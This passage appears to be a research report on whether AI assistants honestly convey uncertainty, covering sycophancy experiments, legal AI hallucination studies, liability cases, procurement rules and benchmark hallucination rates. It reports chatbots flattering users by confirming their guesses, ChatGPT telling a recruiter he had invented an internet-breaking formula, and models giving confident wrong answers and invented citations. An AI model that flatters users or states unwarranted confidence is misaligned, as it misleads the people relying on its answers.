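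| How the chatbot behaved | Participants who found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gave random examples of the true rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Gave examples that contradicted the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Gave examples that confirmed the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Had no instructions about examples | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The chatbot without special instructions had much the same effect as the one told to confirm people's guesses. People shown random examples were five times as likely to find the rule. They were also far less confident, which was appropriate because most of them were still wrong. In a fifth group, the chatbot was told to be enthusiastic and make people feel intelligent. About 11.8% of that group found the rule, so praise alone does not seem to be the main problem.

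More participants dropped out when the examples were random, which makes that group's results a little less certain. The puzzle also gave people no reason to suspect that the chatbot chose examples to please them. Conlon and Schwardmann think regular users have learned to expect some slant and discount it, which could explain why the baseline chatbot in their study improved decisions. That chatbot also raised many arguments against participants' leanings, whereas one that only confirms a guess gives people no information they could use to correct the guess.

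Tests of an assistant's calibration would not detect this problem. The chatbot that offers 8-10-12 doesn't say how likely the user's rule is to be right, so there is no stated confidence to compare with its accuracy. An honest assistant would have to add that the example also fits many other rules.

### When agreement leads to overconfidence

An assistant that agrees with its user becomes overconfident when the user is too sure of something. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a mathematical formula that would break the internet, and that he should warn national security agencies. The reply was both sycophantic and wildly overconfident. But when users are doubtful, an assistant that agrees with them sounds doubtful too. OpenAI listed "validating doubts" among the things its April update did wrong.

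Suppose the evidence gives a 70% chance that a noise in a car comes from the brakes. An honest assistant says 70%, while a sycophantic one gives a number halfway between 70% and the user's own estimate. The last column shows the added penalty for misreporting, using the Brier score from earlier.

| User's belief that it is the brakes | What the assistant says | Result | Added penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
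| 95% | 82.5% | Overconfident | 0.016 |
| 45% | 57.5% | Underconfident | 0.016 |
| 10% | 40% | Overconfident in the wrong answer | 0.090 |

The last case is the most misleading. The assistant now puts the chance that the noise is something else at 60%, when it is really 30%. It sounds tentative but is more overconfident than in the first case, where it sounds almost sure, so counting hedges would give the wrong impression of both.

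Rewarding agreement could therefore make an assistant too sure with confident users and too hesitant with worried ones. In the first two cases, the chances it states average exactly 70%, so a company that checked only the average would miss that both users got a misleading answer.

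## Whether business and regulated buyers demand honest uncertainty

A business that uses AI for legal research, medical notes or customer service often has to pay for the AI's mistakes, so it has more reason than a casual user to want a warning when an answer may be wrong. If enough businesses paid for honest warnings, that demand could offset whatever AI companies gain from consumers by making assistants sound sure. A warning's value depends on how much a mistake would cost and how well the warnings single out wrong answers.

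### When a warning is worth paying for

Suppose an employee can use an AI's answer immediately or ask a colleague to review it first. If the colleague would catch any mistake, the review is worth its cost when:

chance of error × cost of an error > cost of a review

The assistant should flag an answer for review when the chance that it is wrong exceeds the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. For a contract clause where an error would cost $10,000 and a review costs $50, that threshold is 0.5%. For a product description where an error costs $1 and a review costs 50 cents, it is 50%. An answer with a 5% chance of being wrong should be reviewed if it is the contract clause but not if it is the product description.

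Reviewers also miss errors. If the colleague catches only four in five, reviewing a wrong clause prevents an average loss of $8,000 instead of $10,000, and the threshold rises to 0.625%.

The same doubt matters to one buyer and not to the other, so an assistant can't serve both with a phrase such as "I'm not certain". It can instead give a calibrated probability, which each buyer can compare with its own threshold.

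However, a buyer with more at stake needs very accurate uncertainty flags. Suppose an AI drafts 1,000 contract clauses, and 50 of them each contain an error that would cost $10,000.

| What the buyer reviews | Errors caught | Cost of reviews | Cost of missed errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | $0 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Everything | 50 | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| 200 clauses flagged at random | 10 | $10,000 | $400,000 | $410,000 |
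| 200 clauses with fairly good flags | 40 | $10,000 | $100,000 | $110,000 |
| 200 clauses with excellent flags | 48 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 |

Even if the flags caught 40 of the 50 errors, this buyer would do better to ignore them and review everything, because 1.25% of the unflagged clauses would be wrong, well above the 0.5% threshold. With 200 flags, using them saves the buyer money only if they catch at least 47 of the errors.

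Ordinary hedges fall far short of that. In the study of hedging described at the start, even the unhedged answers were wrong about 40% of the time. A buyer with a 0.5% threshold would have to review every such answer, hedged or not, so they would have no reason to pay for the hedges. They might pay for greater accuracy or cheaper reviews.

### Certainty as a selling point

Lawyers should be among the buyers who most want honest uncertainty, since courts can punish them for false statements. But when companies began selling AI tools for legal research, they advertised certainty. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext, a start-up that Thomson Reuters bought for $650 million, made abstention part of its guarantee. It said its assistant, CoCounsel, did not make up facts, because the company had limited it to answering from reliable data "or not to answer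 at all".

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, collected these claims and tested three tools in spring 2024. All three used retrieval-augmented generation, meaning they searched a legal database and gave a language model the documents they found along with the user's question. The researchers wrote or selected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test. They counted a response as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support what it said, and as incomplete if it was a refusal, missed the point or gave no source.

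| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 17% | about 46% |

Ask Practical Law AI, another Thomson Reuters product, failed to give a complete answer to most of the questions, yet almost half of its remaining answers contained a hallucination. A complete answer was therefore weak evidence that the tool was right. Magesh and colleagues attribute the low response rate to its small library, which held only articles by the company's own lawyers. A tool can stop because it can't find a document, without estimating how likely its answer is to be right.

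When this tool and Westlaw's did answer, neither was significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4 working without a legal database. The researchers had even told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary. They deliberately made the questions hard, so error rates would probably be lower in everyday legal work.

The LexisNexis slogan could be true and still mislead. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it named and linked to a real case in which a different judge wrote the opinion. LexisNexis later said it was promising sound links, not perfection.

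These results are old. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution in applying them to current products and notes that both companies disputed them. Thomson Reuters said its internal tests found a lower rate.

No later test has repeated the 2024 questions, but two offer partial comparisons. Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), from the same Stanford group, tested newer tools that survey the laws of all 50 US states in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*. They asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, such as whether a state lets unemployed people keep their benefits while starting a business. Westlaw's tool got 58% right and Lexis+ AI got 64%, while answering "yes" every time would have scored 50%.

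Westlaw's tool reported 596 provisions that did not appear in the answer key, compared with 97 for Lexis+ AI. But Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the provisions in the key, because it left many states off its lists. A lawyer reading such a list can't tell whether the tool checked a state and found nothing or missed the law, so an honest survey would mark the states where its results were uncertain.

The scores may be too low for both companies' tools. Lawyers at the US Department of Labor compiled the answer key and missed some laws. When the researchers corrected for this, their own tool's score rose from 83% to 92%, but they did not correct the commercial tools' scores. Westlaw's tool also accepted only 300 characters of input, so the researchers had to cut most of the background from each question.

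Legal AI did better in a test by the evaluation company Vals AI. According to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), three specialist tools and ChatGPT each answered between 79% and 81% of 210 research questions correctly, while lawyers averaged 71%. Some specialist tools responded that they couldn't find the right documents. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part, and a third large supplier, vLex, withdrew before publication.

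Vals AI based half of each overall score on accuracy, 40% on source quality and 10% on presentation. A tool would have earned no separate credit for correctly warning that an answer had a 30% chance of being wrong. Business buyers who choose by such a ranking could therefore reward guessing for the same reason AI developers' benchmarks do.

Slogans show what sellers thought lawyers would pay for, but they don't show that lawyers would reject a tool that was honest about its errors, because lawyers hardly had the chance to buy one. Magesh and colleagues found that no legal AI company had published the error rates that lawyers would need to compare tools. Some large buyers run their own tests. Paul Weiss, a law firm with annual revenue of more than $2 billion, evaluated the legal assistant Harvey but published no results. Small firms can't easily afford their own tests, so they have to rely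 more on advertising.

### Citations as a substitute for stated doubt

Citations make it cheaper for a buyer to find out whether an answer is wrong, but they don't give the probability that it is. If a link to the right page cuts the cost of reviewing the contract clause from $50 to $10, the minimum chance of error that justifies a review falls from 0.5% to 0.1%, and the buyer should check more answers than before.

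Vals AI's results suggest that sources distinguish the specialist tools from ChatGPT. ChatGPT matched the specialist tools' average accuracy of 80% but scored 70% for its sources, against their 76%. Thomson Reuters now advertises "Fiduciary-Grade AI". *Redline comparison for AI legal research at small US law firms*, a guide by Ju on the company's website, compares products on authoritative content, expertise and defensibility. A lawyer can defend an answer to a client or a judge by pointing to a good source, which may be more useful than saying the answer was 90% likely to be right.

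But a citation saves work only if it supports the claim. A link to a real but irrelevant case is harder to spot than an invented one, because the reader has to open the case and understand it. Longer answers also contain more claims to check, and Westlaw's averaged 350 words in the 2024 test, twice as many as Ask Practical Law AI's. Magesh and colleagues concluded that lawyers had to choose between verifying everything, which would undercut the time saved, and taking a risk they couldn't measure. With reliable flags, lawyers could check only the flagged claims, provided their professional duties allowed it.

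### Who pays when an answer is wrong

Courts have so far mostly held the people who file false citations responsible for them. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a paper on legal AI, cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court cases affected by AI hallucinations, more than half of them (1,264) from 2026. These cases show that the threat of sanctions hasn't stopped people from filing unchecked answers. Lawyers haven't necessarily become more careless, since growing use of AI and more thorough reporting could both have raised the count.

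Specialist tools haven't removed the problem either. In April 2026, a US federal appeals court ruled in *United States v. Farris* on a brief that a lawyer's staff had prepared with CoCounsel. The brief cited real cases but included some false quotations. The court said, as quoted by LLRX, that lawyers must carefully check every citation, whatever tool they use. California's bar association has proposed adding a similar duty to its rules.

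A duty to check everything weakens the demand for uncertainty flags. If a lawyer must review all 1,000 clauses in the earlier example, even excellent flags don't reduce the number to review, although they might show where to look hardest. Under this rule, the seller of the tool also pays little directly for errors. The seller loses money if disappointed lawyers cancel their subscriptions, but a lawyer who checks everything may be satisfied with a tool that never flags uncertainty.

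In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal made Air Canada pay for what its chatbot had told a customer. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for travel after a death in the family. It said that customers could apply within 90 days of the date on the ticket, even after travelling, but linked to a page that said the opposite. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had said.

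The tribunal rejected that argument. It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not explained why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

This gives a company a reason to have its chatbot admit doubt, but the reason is weak if few misled customers go to a tribunal. If referring a question to staff costs $5 and every wrong answer costs $812, the chatbot should refer any question on which its chance of error is above about 0.6%. But most customers who get a wrong answer won't go to a tribunal. If only one in 100 does, the expected cost of an error falls to about $8, and the threshold rises to about 62%. The company would then lose little by letting the chatbot guess, unless it also cared about the customers it had misled.

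The tribunal's reasoning also leaves companies an easier defence, which is to display a general notice that the chatbot makes mistakes. Air Canada argued that its contract terms protected it, but it lost that point because it never produced them. A company that did display a notice might reduce its liability without helping customers judge which answers to doubt. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada gave no information about how its chatbot worked, so the case is an early sign of how courts might assign liability, not a settled rule about language models.

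Business customers can recover money through contracts. In 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to partly refund the Australian government for a report that cost about A$440,000, after an academic found invented references and a false quotation from a court judgment in it. Deloitte had used an OpenAI model for some of the work. The refund shifted part of the government's loss to Deloitte but did not make OpenAI pay. Deloitte could respond by buying a more candid model, or just by having someone check the references.

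Insurers could put a price on such losses. Some have moved to exclude generative AI from general liability policies, and the insurance-data company Verisk has published standard wording for these exclusions. Others offer special cover. In 2025, the start-up Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London launched a policy that pays for certain losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. This gives the buyer a reason to measure the tool's overall performance, but the policy would reward warnings on individual answers only if they reduced the losses the insurer had to cover.

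### Duties to disclose an error rate

Most existing rules concern average error rates, which can be reported honestly without helping a user recognise a wrong answer. A hospital might know that its software makes a serious mistake in one medical summary out of 1,000, but a doctor reading a particular summary still wouldn't know whether it contained such a mistake.

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells hospitals software that summarises patients' conditions and treatment. The law firm WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) reports that Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. Four large Texas hospitals gave the company patient data. The state's attorney general alleged that the company's advertised figures were false or misleading.

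Under the decision rule, an error rate that low would make most reviews pointless. If a review costs $50 and a summary has a one-in-100,000 chance of a severe error, the review is worth paying for only if the error would cost more than $5 million. An exaggerated accuracy claim could therefore persuade a hospital to drop the checks that would have exposed the exaggeration.

A hospital would also struggle to test such a claim. If staff checked 1,000 typical summaries and found no severe errors, they could be about 95% confident only that the true rate was below roughly 0.3%. To be as confident that the rate was below one in 100,000, they would need to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors.

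The settlement requires Pieces to define any accuracy measure it advertises and explain how it calculated it, or to hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. These advertising duties last five years. Pieces must also tell customers about known limitations and the risk of harm from inaccurate output. It paid no financial penalty, according to HIPAA Journal. The terms that WilmerHale describes do not require the software to mark individual summaries as doubtful.

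The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. Article 15 requires providers to state in the instructions for use how accurate a system is and how they measured its accuracy. Article 13 requires systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output. A provider might meet that requirement by showing a confidence level with each result, but the article doesn't specifically require one. The EU set August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk duties and has since moved to postpone them.

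Medical guidance comes closer to addressing uncertainty in individual answers. In 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration recommended that software advising clinicians point out unknowns in the case at hand, such as missing or corrupted patient data. A warning about missing data would help a doctor about to rely on an incomplete record, but it wouldn't show when the model's interpretation of complete data is uncertain.

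### The US government's purchasing rule

President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), comes closest to creating a legal duty to express uncertainty in each answer. The order is mainly about political bias, but it also requires US agencies to buy only language models developed to be truthful, and says that these models "shall acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory".

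This is a real counter-demand, since a supplier that breaks the contract and doesn't fix the problem can lose the business and have to pay for removing the model. But the wording leaves a large gap, because it covers questions on which the available evidence is weak, such as the causes of a poorly understood disease, but doesn't clearly cover those on which the evidence is good and the model doesn't know it. For example, a stranger's birthday may appear in a reliable register, so a model that guessed it wrongly might not breach this clause, although the general duty to be truthful would still apply.

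Agencies also have little guidance on how to check compliance. The Office of Management and Budget's memo implementing the order, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), sets out what agencies must request from every supplier and what they may request for more assurance.

| Agencies must request | Agencies may also request |
|---|---|
| A policy on acceptable use | Instructions telling the model how to respond when information is incomplete or contradictory |
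| Summary documents about the model, system or data | Test scores for honesty or accuracy on ambiguous and straightforward questions |
| Guides for users | Features that make the model cite its sources |
| A way for users to report answers that break the rules | Details of changes made by a reseller |

The evidence most relevant to honest uncertainty is all in the right-hand column. An agency can comply with the memo without asking for any of it, and even the optional tests don't measure calibration. The summary documents in the left-hand column often contain benchmark scores, but those scores could come from tests that reward guessing.

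Lawfare, a legal-affairs site, criticised the memo for not making clear how a model should determine whether an analysis is accurate. But Lawfare went too far in suggesting that models have no means of judging factuality. Steyvers and colleagues showed that even older models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. The practical problem is that the memo doesn't specify how well a model must do this or how an agency should test it.

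Agencies have begun to adopt the requirements. Under the memo, they had to update their purchasing policies by March 2026, and the Department of Energy (2026) passed the two principles on to its purchasing staff in a letter that May. The requirements apply to new contracts and, where practicable, to existing ones, but not to national security systems. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the Office of Management and Budget decides otherwise. A supplier therefore has to decide whether to pay to retrain a model for a rule that may soon lapse, when giving the model a few lines of instructions might satisfy the agency until then.

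### Changing the product or the shared model

Many business tools run on the same underlying models as consumer assistants. Westlaw's 2024 tool, for example, appeared to rely on OpenAI's GPT-4. A business that wants more caution can often get it from the software around the model, but that added caution doesn't reach consumers who use the same model through a chatbot.

The software around a language model can greatly affect how often its answers contain unsupported claims. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight systems that combined four language models with two ways of searching for documents. They asked each system about the EU's data-protection law and a national civil code, then counted the answers with at least one claim that the reference evidence contradicted or didn't support.

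| Model and search method | Data-protection law | Civil code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with keyword search | 20.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5 with search by meaning | 36.2% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3 8B with keyword search | 29.5% | 45.8% |
| Llama 3 8B with search by meaning | 48.3% | 32.1% |

GPT-5 produced far fewer flawed answers with keyword search. The choice of model also mattered. With keyword search, switching from the small Llama model to GPT-5 cut the share of flawed answers about the civil code by more than four fifths. These were research systems, so the figures don't measure how any particular commercial tool performs.

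A software company can handle some kinds of uncertainty without help from the model's developer. It can make the tool abstain when a search finds no relevant document, send certain topics to a person, or run the same question twice and flag conflicting answers. It can also adjust the threshold for review for each customer. The government expects this kind of adaptation, since its memo mentions customisable instructions and controls that resellers add.

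Other kinds depend more on the shared model. Software that has to distinguish a 0.3% chance of error from a 3% chance needs good estimates, and the model's own probabilities are an obvious source. If training has made them unreliable, the software company can try to correct them using answers that people have checked. This works best for repetitive tasks with plenty of such examples. A law firm asking unusual questions would benefit more if the developer trained the model to be well calibrated.

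Developers might favor honest uncertainty if business customers mattered enough to them. According to 2025 press reports, businesses provided about 80% of Anthropic's revenue, while consumers provided about 70% of OpenAI's. By that measure, Anthropic had more to gain from satisfying buyers who suffer the consequences of errors. But those buyers don't necessarily demand honest uncertainty. Many were paying for help with programming, where running the code exposes many mistakes and a stated probability may add little.

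*Commit or Abstain?* reports research on eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of invented legal citations did not consistently fall. GPT-5.1 invented them more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. This is a small piece of evidence that three years of public sanctions against lawyers were not enough to steadily reduce this very visible kind of error in the models lawyers share with other users. But lawyers are only a small part of OpenAI's market, and the company could have been responding to business customers in other ways.

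Even if business and consumer products shared a better-calibrated model, the consumer assistant wouldn't necessarily be more candid. A company could let a bank's software read the model's probabilities and send an answer rated 82% likely for review, while instructing its consumer chatbot to answer smoothly and leave the probabilities out.

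## How well current assistants admit what they do not know

If consumer demand makes assistants overconfident, current products should sound surer than their accuracy warrants and should rarely say they don't know. Both problems should be worst at the companies that depend most on ordinary users' approval, and should grow as those companies compete harder. The predictions about companies matter most, because even without user demand, developers could cause overconfidence and guessing by choosing models with tests that score only accuracy.

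### How AA-Omniscience scores an answer

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, described a benchmark that separates wrong answers from admissions of ignorance. They work for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. They drew 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources, covering 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns:

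net score = % right − % wrong

A model that declines a question, or answers only part of it, neither gains nor loses. The company also publishes a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly answered + declined)

The hallucination rate is the share of missed questions on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of holding back. It is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are wrong. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reported that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon hallucinated "at 4.2% on factual questions". But the model got at least 45% of the questions right, so it missed at most 55%, and its wrong answers made up at most about 2.3% of the whole test.

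The latest results come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision that dropped questions most models had come to answer correctly. Developers could have trained on the questions that are public, but scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points across 86 models.

### The results in late 2026

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest net score in December 2026, at 67, and the highest accuracy, at 79%. The difference means that it got about 12% of the questions wrong, which is 57% of those it didn't get right (or anywhere from 51% to 63%, given rounding in the published figures). Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate, but its net score was below the third-highest score of 64, so it can't have got more than about 65% of the questions right.

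The table also includes OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from earlier in the year, which is no longer the company's newest model and was tested on the older, somewhat easier set of questions. Artificial Analysis reports that it had the highest accuracy in April, at 57%. *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a June blog post on arrowtsx.dev, gives its hallucination rate as 86%. The other percentages are calculated from the published ones.

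| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Wrong, out of questions missed | Right, out of full answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 61% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 87% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 45–65% | about 2% | 33–53% | 4% | 95–98% |

AA-Omniscience doesn't score stated probabilities, so the last column gives only a rough estimate of calibration error. If a user takes an unhedged answer as a claim of near certainty, the gap between claimed and actual accuracy is about 39 points for GPT-5.5, 13 for Fable 5.2 and no more than 5 for Carbon.

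However, a high hallucination rate does not prove overconfidence. If Fable 5.2 had said it was "87% sure" of every answer it gave, its confidence would have matched its accuracy on average, but its hallucination rate would still have been 57%. The test grades responses as right, wrong, partly answered or declined, with no separate category for answers that state a probability. It therefore mainly measures whether models abstain, which is only one way of being honest about uncertainty.

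The scores also depend on the penalty for each error. The next table recalculates them with other penalties, assuming the models would have answered the same questions.

| Points lost per error | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79 | 45 to 65 |
| 1 (the published rule) | 67 | 43 to 64 |
| 3 | 43 | 38 to 61 |
| 9 | −29 | 24 to 52 |

Fable 5.2 is the best choice for help with a pub quiz. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, Carbon is the best choice, and using no assistant is better than using Fable 5.2's unfiltered answers.

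A model that can answer very few questions correctly can also get a low hallucination rate by declining nearly all of them. MiniCPM5-1B, a model small enough to run on a phone, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis's list in June 2026, at 1%. Carbon's 4% is more impressive because it answered about half or more of the questions correctly.

### Fewer errors without more candour

Suppose last year's model answered 50 of 100 questions correctly and this year's model answers 80 correctly. Each model gives a wrong answer to 60% of the remaining questions and admits it doesn't know the other 40%. Errors fall from 30 to 12 and the net score (correct answers minus errors) rises from 20 to 68, so users and reviewers will reasonably say the new model hallucinates much less. But it is no more likely than the old one to admit when it doesn't know something.

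Users may be less likely to catch the remaining mistakes, because someone who has seen four good answers in a row has less reason to check the fifth.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, also gave wrong answers more often than it admitted uncertainty. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of its system card (the report a developer publishes about a model's tests and risks), gives results for 100Q-Hard, Anthropic's own set of difficult factual questions. Mythos Preview got 60.1% right and was unsure on 12.9%, which leaves 27% wrong. Although it was much more accurate than the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, which got 41% right, it still gave a wrong answer to about two thirds of the questions it did not get right. Anthropic's main measure on this test, right answers minus wrong ones, does penalise wrong guesses.

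OpenAI's published error rates also mostly measure accuracy. In 2025, OpenAI compared GPT-5 with older models on real ChatGPT requests, with web browsing turned on.

| Model | Replies with a major factual error | Correct claims per reply |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| GPT-4o | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| GPT-5 (main) | 11.6% | 5.9 |

The thinking version made far fewer serious errors while offering nearly as many correct claims, so it didn't improve simply by claiming less, though that may explain part of the main version's improvement. In a later OpenAI test, reported by the news site Aigazine, 7.3% of replies from GPT-5's thinking version contained a major error, rising to 8.8% for GPT-5.1 and falling to 5.8% for GPT-5.2. Users would need to know whether errors came with a warning or were stated flatly, but none of these figures separates the two.

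### Successive models from the same company

At the end of 2025, models rarely held back when they did not know an answer. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models had a net score above zero on AA-Omniscience. Gemini 3 Pro led with 13, mainly because it knew more than the others. The share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to answer correctly is a better guide than the net score to whether companies have taught their models to hold back.

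The table tracks four companies. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 are estimates based on their accuracy and net scores. OpenAI's figures come from the SimpleQA results that Kalai and colleagues published.

| Company | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro (late 2025): roughly 90% | Gemini 4 Carbon (November 2026): 4% |
| xAI | Grok 4 (2025): roughly 65% | Grok 4.20 (April 2026): 17% |
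| OpenAI, on SimpleQA | o4-mini: 99% | GPT-5-thinking-mini: 33% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 (June 2026): 48% | Claude Fable 5.2 (December 2026): about 57% |

Three of the four became much more willing to decline to answer during a period of intense competition, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. OpenAI's row is the least secure of the three because it compares two small models, and because GPT-5.5 later gave a wrong answer instead of declining on 86% of the AA-Omniscience questions it did not get right. That is a different test, but it provides no evidence that the smaller model's caution had carried over to the company's leading model.

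Anthropic seems to have moved the other way. The rise from 48% to 57% could partly reflect the new set of questions, although dropping easy questions should affect accuracy more than this rate, since models rarely got them wrong. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, also suggests this. Without web access, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right and more wrong answers. Its net score was slightly lower because the extra answers were wrong a little more often than right, so it would have scored at least as well by declining those questions.

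But Anthropic's models haven't all become less reliable. In its June card for Claude Sonnet 5, the company reported that hallucination had "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. Reliability can evidently improve in one model and decline in another, even when the same company releases them within months of each other.

### Do consumer companies do worse?

Early results fitted the prediction fairly well. When AA-Omniscience launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that Anthropic's models did well because they hallucinated little, while OpenAI's and xAI's relied on higher accuracy. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a hallucination rate of 86%, compared with 36% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Demand for confident answers would produce this pattern, since Anthropic earned most of its money from businesses and OpenAI from consumers.

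The Gemini results don't fit an explanation based on type of customer. Google competes with OpenAI for the same mass audience, yet two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, had the lowest hallucination rates of any models in December, at about 4% each. Anthropic's best model had a much higher rate. Google's business didn't change enough between Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 to explain a drop from roughly 90% to 4%, so something else must have caused most of it.

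A comparison of so few companies can't be strong evidence. If five companies were ranked at random, the one most dependent on consumers would come last one time in five.

The June blog post instead proposes that very large models trained on a great many facts learn to always have an answer. Its evidence is that DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), has a hallucination rate of 94%, while GLM-5.2, with less than half as many, has a rate of 28%. The post's own figures undermine this argument. It estimates that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both have between one and two trillion parameters, but their hallucination rates were 36% and 86%. Size more plausibly affects how much a model knows than whether it admits what it does not know.

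Extra computation doesn't seem to make much difference either, at least for Fable 5.2. Its accuracy rises from 77% on the "High" setting to 79% on "Max", while the share of wrong answers stays at 12% or 13%.

Training is therefore the most likely cause of the largest changes. A developer can reward a model for declining when it would probably be wrong, and the experiments on calibrated rewards showed that this can work with little loss of accuracy. Google's results suggest that a leading company can get a capable model to abstain on almost everything it doesn't know, but they don't show how many correct answers the model gave up as a result. If Carbon declined many questions that it had, say, a 60% chance of getting right, some users would have preferred a best guess with that probability stated.

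### What users meet in a chatbot

In ordinary use, an assistant can often look things up, and questions are vaguer than in factual tests without web access. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is closer to ordinary use. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* gives the number of models as five. Full Fact's staff then hand-marked repeated answers to 22 of the questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

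Full Fact judged the answers on factuality, timeliness, consistency, civic responsibility and transparency. Transparency included whether the chatbot communicated uncertainty and acknowledged its limits. Many answers were accurate and reliable, and no model repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes presented old information as current, and several described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied to all four nations.

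Inconsistent answers to repeated questions are part of the "confidence problem" in the report's title because they can reveal overconfidence. Suppose a chatbot gives one figure for a benefit payment on 50 of 70 days and a different figure on the other 20. If the true amount never changed, the chatbot was right at most 71% of the time. If it also expressed no doubt on any of those days, it was overconfident. An observer who saw all the answers could tell this without knowing the correct figure, but a user who asked only once could not.

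The mistake about the four nations needs a different remedy. An honest assistant would say where the rule applies or ask where the user lives. Saying "I'm 80% sure" would not help someone in Scotland who had just read an English rule.

In a separate trial, Full Fact asked chatbots about false claims circulating online and identified 39 major errors in the first five months. Most of the models it asked identified an AI-generated picture of a damaged aircraft window as real. Some chatbots corrected themselves days later, often citing Full Fact's own articles, while others kept giving wrong answers. The trial concentrated on claims likely to mislead, and the error count doesn't give a rate without the total number of answers. Still, the results suggest that search access helps only once someone has published a reliable correction.

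### Health questions

Health questions are harder because often nobody knows the answer. McNeil (2026) wrote in *Where does AI overstate the evidence on health?* that AI almost never replies "we don't know" to them. McNeil founded Metafact, which has a commercial interest in expert review of health claims and so in doubts about AI's answers.

The best evidence in McNeil's article is a study of 1,567 medical treatments, drawn from a random sample of Cochrane reviews (careful summaries of all the research on a medical question). It found high-certainty evidence on the main outcome for only about 10% of the treatments. The evidence was of moderate certainty at best for another 30%, and of low or very low certainty for 58%. An assistant that answered every question about treatments in the same confident tone would therefore overstate the evidence most of the time, even if it had read and remembered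 all of it.

Cochrane's reviewers publish their certainty ratings, so a language model can learn them or look them up. McNeil therefore goes too far in arguing that models can't make these distinctions because they predict likely text and don't weigh studies. Testing would show whether assistants pass the ratings on to users.

McNeil also cites an audit in which researchers put 50 health questions to each of five free chatbots. The chatbots declined to answer only twice in 250 responses. Ticong (2026), in *Grok Had Highest Share of ‘Highly Problematic’ Health Answers*, reported that 49.6% of the answers were problematic to some degree. The audit is strong evidence that the chatbots were inaccurate, but weak evidence about whether they decline when they should, because every question had a clear, evidence-based answer (BMJ Future Health, 2026). The right response was usually to give that answer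 and correct the user's mistake. The researchers also worded the questions to nudge chatbots towards false answers, and they tested models from 2025.

The accuracy figures still show where confidence is least deserved. About a quarter of the answers on vaccines and cancer were problematic, compared with about two thirds of those on stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. An assistant could warn users more often about the second group of topics without judging each answer separately.

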